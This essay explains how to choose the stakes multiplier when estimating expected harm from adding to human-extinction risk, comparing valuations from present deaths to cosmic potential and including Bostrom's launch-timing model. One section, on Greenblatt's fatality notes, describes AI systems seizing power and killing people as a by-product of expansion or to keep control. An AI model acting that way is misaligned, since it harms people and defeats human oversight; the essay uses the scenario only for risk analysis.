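# How much is at stake when one person adds to the risk of human extinction: choosing the multiplier for an expected-harm estimate

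## What the multiplier does in an expected-harm estimate

Expected harm measures how bad a risky act is before anyone knows its outcome. It is the probability that the act causes a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss. If a chemical plant has a one in a thousand chance of an explosion that would kill 50 people, its expected harm is 0.05 deaths, and a regulator can compare that number with the price of a safer plant. The number is an average over many imagined repetitions, so it may not match any possible outcome.

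Some researchers apply the same arithmetic to human extinction, and to the part one person plays in making it more likely. This is harder than it was for the chemical plant, because the probability is tiny and people disagree by enormous factors about the size of the loss. The narrowest valuation counts only *present deaths*, meaning everyone alive at the time of extinction. A broader one adds *lost future generations*, the people who would later have lived on Earth. Some writers also add *cosmic potential*, the biological or digital lives that might exist if humanity settled other star systems.

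For a single contributor the formula is

expected harm = Δp × M

where Δp (read "delta p") is the added risk, the amount by which the contributor raises the probability of extinction, and M is the stakes multiplier, the number that stands for what extinction would destroy.

Suppose we know that an AI researcher's work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Then Δp = 10⁻⁶, and any remaining disagreement about the expected harm is about M. The overall level of danger doesn't affect the estimate. If extinction has probability p without the researcher's work, the expected loss is p × M. With the work it is (p + Δp) × M, so the difference is Δp × M whatever p is. Someone who thinks humanity faces a 1 percent risk and someone who thinks it faces 20 percent can therefore agree on the expected harm from this researcher's work, provided they agree on Δp and M.

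In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites his estimate alongside the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent. If people in the field think the total risk is this high, each of them has reason to ask how much expected harm their own share of it represents.

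### Eight thousand deaths or ten billion

The mathematician Olle Häggström worked through almost exactly this case in August 2025, with a company in the place of the researcher. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asked what probability of killing everyone would be acceptable in the release of a new AI model, and tried one in a million. With 8 billion people alive,

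10⁻⁶ × 8 × 10⁹ = 8,000 expected deaths,

which he called "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on."

He then changed one input. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated, on assumptions meant to be conservative, that 10¹⁶ people (ten million billion) could still live on Earth. With that number in place of the current population,

10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁰, or 10 billion expected deaths.

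The second result is 1.25 million times the first and exceeds the number of people now alive. In both lines, the same company releases the same model with the same chance of disaster. "Deaths" is a loose word for the second total, since nearly all of the 10 billion are people who would never be born.

Häggström doesn't fully trust either estimate. He thinks the 8,000 deserves very serious weight, but he doesn't conclude from the multiplication alone that such a risk is forbidden, because decision theorists still disagree about whether one may multiply a very small probability by a very large loss. His worry about the 10 billion is different. He has come to regard the appeal to future lives as "an impractical detour" when arguing for action on AI, since the people alive today could die within years. That objection is about persuasion and doesn't change the size of the loss. If future lives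 should be counted, the estimate that omits them is too low by a factor of about a million.

### The microdoom

Since 2023, people who estimate the value of careers in AI safety have used the term "microdoom" for a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. They first used it to measure risk averted. In rough models from that year, which assumed a safety workforce of about 350, one additional safety researcher averted between 10 and 49 microdooms. The unit can also measure added risk, and the researcher's Δp in the running case is one microdoom.

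Users of the unit soon converted it into lives at very different rates. Multiplying by the 8 billion people now alive gives 8,000 lives per microdoom. At $5,000 per life saved, roughly what the most cost-effective global health charities achieve, averting one microdoom is worth about $40 million. Multiplying instead by the 10³⁶ people who might ultimately inhabit the Milky Way gives 10³⁰ lives, about 10²⁶ times as many.

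Some responded by leaving the result in microdooms. Suppose one person expects 10²⁰ future people and another expects 10⁴⁰. They will disagree about how many lives a project saves, but they can agree that averting 20 microdooms does twice as much good as averting 10, because M multiplies both and cancels in the comparison. This works when every option changes the same probability, but a researcher who wants to weigh one added microdoom against a salary, a cured disease or a donation to a malaria charity still needs a value of M to convert between the different units.

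A count of microdooms also depends on an often unstated assumption about how long the danger will last, because a microdoom is a share of *total* risk over the whole future. Two people may agree on how much a project cuts the risk in the coming decade and still differ a hundredfold on how many microdooms it averts. One may expect the danger to pass after this decade, in which case nearly all of the reduction lasts. The other may expect a thousand equally dangerous years to follow, in which case a later disaster will probably undo most of it.

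A microdoom can also be a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe that some or all people survive but that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, possibly in comfort, but lose all meaningful influence over the long-term course of events. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people who quote a probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include collapse or a loss of control over society. One microdoom of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, whereas the number for one microdoom of comfortable disempowerment could be close to zero. The running case concerns extinction, so the figure of 8,000 still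 applies.

### An older version, for a particle collider

The calculation predates the worry about AI. Around 2000, physicists were asked to rule out the possibility that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, would create a "killer strangelet". This hypothetical particle would fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Dar and colleagues argued from the observed rate of exploding stars that the probability of this over the machine's ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and called this a safe and stringent bound.

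Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the world population of the time, about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. A second group's most cautious bound, about 10⁻⁵, gave 60,000. Both numbers are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk could well be zero, as it is under accepted theory. He tests a bound by asking whether one would go ahead if the true probability equaled it.

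Kent argues that expected deaths matter even when the most likely outcome by far is that nobody dies. His argument uses two principles from standard risk analysis. The first, risk aversion, holds that a gamble is at least as bad as its average outcome. The second holds that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one. Together they imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120. Kent thinks it clear that the collider would not have received political authorization if everyone had known that it would kill exactly 120 people.

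Translating the probability into certain deaths is useful because people have settled views about an experiment that kills 120 people and almost none about a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the global population. As Kent reports it, he gave no argument. An opponent could argue against the multiplication by rejecting a premise, for instance by holding that probabilities below some threshold deserve no weight, but someone who accepts both of Kent's principles cannot object in this way.

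Kent also compared the collider with existing policy. British nuclear waste guidelines required operators to keep reducing the risk of accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people until it fell below one in a million per year. Scaling that standard from about five deaths to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. A researcher who added a one-in-a-million risk of extinction in a single year would exceed that limit by a factor of a billion, even counting only people alive today.

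Only then did Kent bring future people in. He supposed a population of about 10¹⁰, lives of 100 years, and a billion more years on a habitable Earth:

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives.

That is ten million times the present population in his round figures, and it lowers the acceptable risk from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² per year. Kent offers the estimate as a crude starting point. He also asks, if the loss of future lives is a cost, "a cost to whom?" This has been a difficulty for such estimates ever since. Kent answers that it is a cost both to the people who never come to exist and to the living, who lose their descendants, but he concedes that each answer raises problems.

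### What the formula leaves open

In the notation of probability theory the calculation is a special case of a general identity. Let E be an event such as extinction, and let L be the loss, which is zero if E does not happen. Then

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E].

The left side is the expected loss. On the right, P(E) is the probability of the event, and E[L | E] is the average loss given that the event occurs. (The E before a square bracket means "expected value of"; the E inside is the event.) Sienicki and Sienicki state this identity in their discussion of AI risk and add that it does not assign an agreed value to humanity's future. The identity holds for any L, whether an estimator measures it in deaths, life-years, dollars or units of well-being.

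The second factor, M, is an average over all the ways the future might have gone without the extinction. If there is one chance in a thousand that humanity would have settled the galaxy and produced 10³⁶ lives, that prospect contributes 10³³ to M. Many quoted multipliers are the number of lives in a single favourable scenario, and anyone who puts such a number into the formula is assuming that the scenario was certain.

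The short form Δp × M also assumes that the contributor changes only the probability of extinction and not the average loss if it happens. Work that brings the date of a catastrophe forward changes M, because the victims would have had more of their lives left. The product leaves out losses and benefits that arise without extinction, such as jobs lost to AI or diseases cured by it, so an overall judgment of the researcher's work has to add them separately.

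### How many, how much, and answerable for what

Disputes about M usually run together questions that have different kinds of answer.

*How many lives would extinction destroy or prevent?* This is mostly a factual question, though a very uncertain one. Demographers can count the people alive now, but the number of later people depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted, how large its population would have been and whether it would have left the Earth. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ and Kent's 10¹⁷ differ only on this question.

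*How much does each life count?* The first choice is the unit. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* counts life-years: 8.3 billion people with 40 years left each have a total of 332 billion. In the running case, that gives 332,000 expected life-years, which is the same loss as 8,300 expected deaths. But the two measures don't always change together. The paper puts extinction 30 years from now, when the people now living would have only ten of their 40 years left, so the total falls to 83 billion life-years.

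The harder choice is the weight of people who do not yet exist. Let w be the value of a possible future life as a fraction of a present one. With Häggström's two inputs,

M = 8 × 10⁹ + w × 10¹⁶.

The expected harm is 8,000 if w = 0, when only the living count, and 10 billion if w = 1. Present and future people contribute equally when w is about one in 1.25 million, so future people account for most of the expected harm even if their lives get a hundred-thousandth of the weight of present ones. The estimate stays near 8,000 only if w is zero or extraordinarily small. Whether it should be that small is a question for moral philosophy, and better forecasts can't settle it.

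*What is the contributor responsible for?* Someone could believe that extinction would be a million times worse than 8 billion deaths and still deny that a researcher who risks it has done a wrong of that size. Killing a living person violates a claim that person has, but it is much less clear that preventing a birth violates anyone's claim. An estimate meant to rank research funding may therefore need a different multiplier from one meant to judge a person's conduct, even if whoever makes the estimates has settled views on the first two questions.

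### The candidates side by side

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) discounts future births for the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause. It assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2 percent chance of such an extinction in each generation, then halves the future total because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent. Including people alive today, this puts about 90 billion people at stake. If Δp is already a probability of extinction, the halving should be removed, which raises M to roughly 170 billion. Hazem later corrected errors in the post's forecasts of AI risk and warned that other numbers in it were probably wrong too, so the method deserves more trust than the total.

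At the other end, Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts the expected number of future lives at around 10³⁰, most of them digital, and at around 10²⁸ even for someone extremely pessimistic about expansion into space. Both figures are averages over scenarios, as the identity requires. Bostrom's largest figures, for intergalactic settlement and uploaded minds, are higher still. Häggström notes that some of them yield trillions of expected deaths at a probability of only 10⁻³⁰, so those figures must be at least 10⁴².

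The table applies each multiplier to the researcher who adds one in a million.

| Valuation | What M counts | Source of M | M | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present deaths | People alive now | Häggström | 8 × 10⁹ lives | 8,000 lives |
| Present deaths, in life-years | 40 remaining years for each of 8.3 billion people | *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* | 3.32 × 10¹¹ life-years | 332,000 life-years |
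| Lost future generations | The living and later births, reduced for background risk and possible recovery | Hazem | about 9 × 10¹⁰ lives | about 90,000 lives |
| Lost future generations | Possible future people on Earth | Bostrom, as used by Häggström | 10¹⁶ lives | 10 billion lives |
| Lost future generations | 10¹⁰ people at a time for a billion years | Kent | 10¹⁷ lives | 100 billion lives |
| Cosmic potential | Expected future lives, on pessimistic assumptions about expansion | Newberry | 10²⁸ lives | 10²² lives |
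| Cosmic potential | Expected future lives, main estimate | Newberry | 10³⁰ lives | 10²⁴ lives |
| Cosmic potential | Possible inhabitants of the Milky Way | Figure in use among people who count in microdooms | 10³⁶ lives | 10³⁰ lives |
| Cosmic potential | Intergalactic settlement and uploaded minds | Bostrom's largest figures, as described by Häggström | at least 10⁴² lives | at least 10³⁶ lives |

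## Counting the people alive now

The 8,000 expected deaths in the running case come from setting M at the 8 billion people now alive. This is the smallest of the candidate multipliers and the easiest to defend, because it requires no view about people who don't yet exist. But 8 billion is the right number only for an event that kills everyone. It also doesn't account for how many years each person loses, or how the same research might benefit them.

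### How many people an AI takeover would kill

Published probabilities of AI catastrophe often refer to an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems that act against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Some or most people might survive that, so the multiplier becomes

M = f × N

where N is the number of people alive and f is the share of them who die, on average, if the event happens. For extinction, f = 1.

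In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts f at about 50 percent and the chance that a takeover leads to literal extinction at about 25 percent. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he explains where the numbers come from, so readers can see what they depend on.

Greenblatt starts from the claim that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. They might boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for materials. But he thinks sparing people would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Even a faint wish to keep humans alive could therefore be enough for the AIs to spare them.

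He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least that faint motive, either because they care slightly themselves or because some other party, such as an alien civilization they meet later, would reward them for it. Even then, they might save no one because they are too impatient to accept a delay, are racing one another, or never act on the motive. Allowing for all this, he estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

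AIs might also kill people in order to win power or keep it. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects this to kill about a quarter of the population on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. Finally, some AIs might actively want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that he counts it as death. He gives that a 4 percent chance of ending in extinction. Together these make extinction about 25 percent likely, and in the other 75 percent of takeovers about 35 percent of people die:

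0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

The result depends heavily on how likely the faint motive is. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If, as Greenblatt assumes, AIs without the motive would kill everyone, f would then be at least 85 percent.

For the AI researcher in the running case, the effect depends on what the one in a million measures. If it is the added probability of a takeover, the expected harm is

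10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × 8 × 10⁹ = 4,000 deaths,

or at least 6,800 with the skeptical reader's numbers. If it is the added probability of extinction, as the running case assumes, the figure of 8,000 stands, but it may leave out many deaths. Suppose the researcher's work adds to extinction risk by making takeovers of every kind more likely. If only a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, then one in a million of added extinction risk comes with four in a million of added takeover risk:

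4 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × 8 × 10⁹ = 16,000 deaths.

About half of these people die in takeovers that humanity survives. So learning that most takeovers leave survivors doesn't necessarily reduce the total. The total falls if Δp was a probability of takeover, but rises if Δp was a probability of extinction and the estimate had left out the lesser disasters that come with it.

### Deaths or years of life

Counting life-years instead of deaths gives more weight to the death of a child than to that of a ninety-year-old, because the child loses more years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates the average loss at 40 years per person, which is the rounded difference between global life expectancy at birth (roughly 73) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). For 8 billion people, the total is 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years, of which the researcher's expected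 share is 320,000. The choice of unit matters when comparing this loss with deaths mainly among the old or mainly among the young.

It matters much more if people might otherwise have lived far longer than they do today. Bostrom considers a future in which superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, produces medicine that reverses aging. He assumes that everyone's risk of death would then stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. A person who faces the same risk m every year can expect 1/m more years of life, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400. On that basis extinction costs

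8 × 10⁹ × 1,400 = 1.12 × 10¹³ life-years,

which is 35 times as much. The researcher's expected harm rises from 320,000 life-years to 11.2 million without a single extra victim.

Since M is an average over possible futures, anyone who uses the larger number is assuming that people would certainly have gained the 1,400 years if the catastrophe had not happened. If the chance of such medicine arriving in time is 10 percent, the average person loses

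0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years,

and the expected harm is about 1.4 million life-years.

Some people would also deny that the thousandth year of a life is worth as much as the fortieth. Bostrom discusses the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live beyond it. If that is right, the extra centuries add little to M. He rejects the view, arguing that people undervalue late years because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, all of which the imagined medicine would relieve or remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but weak evidence of how anyone would value a life of 1,400 years.

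The count also depends on when the catastrophe comes, because some people alive today will have died by then and new people will have been born. For the United States, the difference is modest over a decade. Shulman and Thornley calculate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that if the country avoided a global catastrophe in 2035, about 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive in 2025. The rest would go to people born in between. The present-deaths valuation includes them, but a stricter count of people alive today would exclude them.

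### What the living stand to gain

So far, the prospect of longer lives has only increased the estimated loss from extinction. But on Bostrom's assumptions, AI development is also what would let people live that long. An estimate that counts only the living and includes 1,400 years as a loss if AI kills people must therefore also include those years as a gain if AI provides them.

Bostrom's simplest model is a choice between never launching superintelligence and launching it immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone at once. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, they live another 1,400 years if the launch succeeds and no time at all if it fails. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

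(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The general version allows life to become better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the annual risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching gives an average person q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years, and launching gives (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. The second is larger when

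x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The 97 percent threshold depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, with no change in quality, the threshold would be one third. Discounting the future also lowers the threshold. Bostrom often uses a "pure time preference" of 3 percent a year in his later models, meaning that people care 3 percent less about a year of life for each year they must wait for it. That rate cuts the threshold from 97 percent to 44 percent when the choice is between launching now and never launching, because years centuries away then count for almost nothing.

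| Life after a successful launch | Discounting or risk aversion | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, same quality | None | 97% |
| 1,400 years, same quality | Each extra year adds less value than the one before | 93% |
| 1,400 years, twice the quality | 3% a year | 72% |
| 60 years, twice the quality | None | 67% |
| 1,400 years, same quality | 3% a year | 44% |
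| 60 years, same quality | None | 33% |

The second row uses the degree of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics research. With that much risk aversion, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much.

A developer could also wait for safer methods, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait. In the basic version, the risk at launch starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r, while people go on dying at the rate m₀. The launch date that gives the longest average life is

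t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or immediately if this comes out at zero or less. Roughly speaking, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance that an average person dies during the year before benefiting from a successful launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a twentieth each year, the best date is about nine years away, when the chance of killing everyone is still 32 percent.

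That calculation overstates the harm of waiting. A life expectancy of 40 years with a constant risk of death implies that 2.5 percent of people die each year, or 200 million out of 8 billion. The actual number is about 62 million, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so they have more time to wait than the model assumes.

If the researcher's work in the running case brought forward a successful superintelligence that ended most of the 170,000 deaths a day, an acceleration of little more than an hour would save 8,000 lives, enough to offset the expected harm. The running case doesn't specify any such benefit. The work may not speed anything up, the medicine needed may not exist, and it would take years to reach everyone. But this possibility makes it harder to condemn the researcher by counting only present people, because a very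 small chance of a large benefit to them could cancel the 8,000 expected deaths.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Critics have mostly accepted the arithmetic and attacked what it leaves out. One critic began with a footnote where Bostrom says x could stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. The model then treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with the other 3 percent living for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

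He replied that he does not call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that point, and it omits important matters such as who gains and who loses. He also suggested that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. People who object to unequal outcomes have a particular reason to reject the second deal, in which a few live for centuries because the rest have died. These replies are fair, but each relies on something other than expected life-years, so making them amounts to conceding that life-years alone can't settle whether to take the risk.

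In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that the model misdescribes even the people it counts. Living people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. A sum of quality-adjusted years leaves out these wishes. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and Kulveit objected that the patient's wishes play no part in the decision to operate.

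Bostrom answered that the patient presumably still decides, and that setting out the trade-offs first can help. He agreed that people have the preferences Kulveit described. Concern for one's children favors a later launch, while concern for aging parents favors an earlier one. He said the wish that the world should not end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he had set aside for possible future work.

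If many living people care strongly about whether humanity continues, extinction harms them in a way that 8 billion separate deaths would not. The present-deaths valuation, though based only on the interests of the living, would then have to include some value for the future, and M would be larger than 8 billion even for someone who gives no weight to the unborn for their own sake. The strength of this preference is in dispute. Another participant pointed to falling birth rates and to surveys in which people, when asked most directly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

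Others complained that the model omits possible outcomes. A powerful AI, or the people who controlled it, might keep large numbers of people in conditions worse than death, but the worst outcome in the model is zero further years of life. There may also be safer ways to extend life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in cryonics, which preserves bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for existing people. He doubted that progress in either would come quickly, since longevity research has been slow and very few people sign up for cryonics.

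Häggström responded much more angrily in *Full speed ahead!*, where he calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause". He says it lets Bostrom publish an argument for rapid AI development and then, if anyone protests, claim that he was only working out what one moral perspective implies. Häggström also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he cites no survey to support this. His other objection, which doesn't depend on survey evidence, is that Bostrom's paper never discusses consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble.

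Bostrom's general defense against the charge of one-sidedness is that the perspective of existing people may be one component of a more complex view, and so is worth studying by itself. He says he would not endorse it as the correct perspective, all things considered, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. For someone estimating expected harm, the calculation is a good reason to list the possible benefits to living people beside the possible deaths, but no reason to think that the benefits settle the matter once anything besides those people's life expectancy counts.

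### Pricing a small risk of death

When governments compare a risk of death with a cost in money, they often use the *value of a statistical life*, the amount that a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley explain that researchers estimate this value by asking people directly or by observing their choices, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they require for dangerous jobs.

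The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of preventing one expected death in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. At that value, avoiding the researcher's one-in-a-million risk is worth $11.80 to each American. The country's 330 million people would together pay about $3.9 billion to prevent 330 expected American deaths. If every life in the world were valued at the same amount, preventing the 8,000 expected deaths would be worth about $94 billion.

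The $94 billion is more than 2,000 times the $40 million that, as calculated earlier, it might cost to save 8,000 people through health charities. It estimates what people would pay to avoid the risk if they all had American incomes, which most don't. Neither figure measures how bad the deaths are, so anyone giving an estimate in dollars should state which price they used.

Medical economists often price quality-adjusted life-years instead of lives. American analysts frequently use a threshold of $50,000 per year, but Shulman and Thornley note that this figure dates from the mid-1990s and that inflation and economic growth alone would now put it above $100,000. At $100,000, the researcher's 320,000 life-years are worth $32 billion, about a third of the total from pricing lives.

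All of these prices come from ordinary risks, in which one person dies and the rest of society carries on, so they include nothing extra for everyone dying together. If N deaths are more than N times as bad as one, as Kent's second principle allows, multiplying the price of a life by the number of lives gives too low a total.

### Government spending on catastrophic risk

Shulman and Thornley use these prices to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter. They prefer this argument to one based on the far future, which they think would justify sacrifices that voters would never accept.

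Their analysis covers a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they assume that the measures would cut its probability by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. With a world population below 9 billion, each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. The rest is multiplication:

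0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 American lives,

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion.

The benefits might arrive only at the end of the decade, so Shulman and Thornley discount them at 7 percent a year, the highest rate that US regulators use. The discounted benefits are worth $646 billion, compared with a cost of $400 billion. Americans already alive in 2025 receive about $517 billion of those benefits, which is still more than the cost.

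They chose the lowest official value of life, the highest discount rate and a high estimate of the cost. The assumption that matters most is that the program would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and it rests on judgment rather than measurement. They claim that, across a huge number of possible worlds that match the available evidence about ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This is plausible, but if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the program would fail the cost-benefit test on their cautious assumptions. Their own best guess is 0.5 points. With that figure, the $11.8 million value of life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

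The economist Charles Jones asks a related question about AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with a 1 percent risk of death and a value of $10 million per life. Avoiding the risk is then worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year, about $85,000. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

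Willingness to pay isn't enough to set a budget, because the money might not reduce the risk. In Jones's model a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or does not. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the remaining risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's future life, measured in years of current consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. For a quick estimate, Jones uses a risk of 1 percent, a life worth 180 years of consumption and a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01. The right side is then 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income each year.

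In his full baseline, he assumes that spending is more effective. It could eliminate at most half of the 1 percent risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If spending could eliminate only a fifth of the risk, the best share falls to 5.9 percent. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent, the best amount would be zero, because even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to justify the lost consumption.

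Nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, so Jones ran it 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including extinction risks from zero to 2 percent. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, and there is no evidence yet on how much a given sum would reduce the risk. They show that a purely selfish population could have good reason to spend heavily, and that the case for spending fails when the risk is very low and money does little to reduce it.

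For one contributor, the useful part of the model is the price of a small change in risk. That price is $10 million per life, close to the figure the Department of Transportation uses. People choose among risks of about one in a million all the time, so the price is more reliable for risks of that size than for a 1 percent risk, which would cost more than a year's income to avoid.

The main version of the model places no value on future people. Jones also tries a version with one later generation, equal in size to the present population. He values each of its members at twice the remaining life of an average American today, since a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. Adding this generation triples the value lost in extinction and raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

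## Counting the generations who would have lived on Earth

Jones's model adds one later generation, but without extinction there might have been thousands. Researchers who estimate how many people would have been born usually multiply two numbers:

later lives = lives per century × expected number of centuries.

Most published estimates set the number of lives per century equal to the number of people alive at any moment, which would be correct if everyone lived for exactly 100 years. Real lives are shorter, so the true number is somewhat higher. At about 130 million births a year, today's population of 8 billion produces 13 billion lives a century. This error is small compared with the disagreement about the number of centuries, which estimates put at anywhere from fewer than ten to ten million.

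### Sagan, Bostrom and Newberry

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote about nuclear winter, the months of cold and darkness that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Some of his contemporaries argued that killing everyone was only about ten times as bad as killing several hundred million people, since it meant about ten times as many deaths. Sagan (1983) thought this left out most of the loss. He assumed a constant population (there were nearly 5 billion people at the time), lives of 100 years and a future of ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species. Ten million years is 10⁵ centuries, so

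5 × 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 5 × 10¹⁴,

or 500 trillion people still to come. By this measure extinction is about a million times as bad as a war that kills hundreds of millions. Sagan offered the number for anyone who insisted on having one, and added that extinction would also destroy things it doesn't count, such as culture and science.

Bostrom's 10¹⁶, which Häggström borrowed for his second estimate, dates from 2013. Bostrom supposed that a billion people would live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, after which the planet becomes less habitable:

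10⁹ × 10⁷ = 10¹⁶.

The assumed population is conservative, at an eighth of today's, but the assumed duration is a hundred times Sagan's. The philosopher Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that humanity will probably die out long before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. People could live here for a billion years, but that figure is a poor estimate of how long humanity will last.

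Newberry tried to estimate the duration from evidence, and got a much lower total for a humanity that never leaves the Earth. The species has already survived for so long that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, which suggests at least another 87,000 years on average. Other mammal species last between one and ten million years, and species closely related to ours have lasted just under a million. Newberry settles on one million years and combines it with 11 billion lives per century, the population that the UN then projected for 2100:

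1.1 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁴ ≈ 10¹⁴.

The million years allows only for natural disasters, and the estimates of extinction risk this century that Newberry collects, which include human-made dangers, mostly lie between 1 and 20 percent. Newberry nevertheless thinks a million years is cautious, because new dangers can remove at most those million years, while better protection could add hundreds of millions. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that humanity dies out almost at once, a 49 percent chance that it lasts a million years and a 1 percent chance that it lasts a billion. The average is

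0.49 × 1 million + 0.01 × 1 billion ≈ 10.5 million years,

ten times Newberry's figure, even though half the outcomes are close to zero. The argument is valid, but nearly all of the 10.5 million years come from the 1 percent chance of a billion, so it is only as good as the reasons for believing in that chance.

In the running case, the expected harm is 100 million lives using Newberry's total, 500 million using Sagan's, and 10 billion using Bostrom's. Each author assumed that the population would stay level for the whole period.

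### If birth rates stay low

Most demographers expect the population to start shrinking within decades. The United Nations (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s and a fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, where its projection stops. According to *Human Extinction* (2025), the UN assumes that world fertility will fall from 2.25 children per woman in 2024 to 1.84 in 2100. The population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, so extending the UN's central projection far enough leads to a population of zero.

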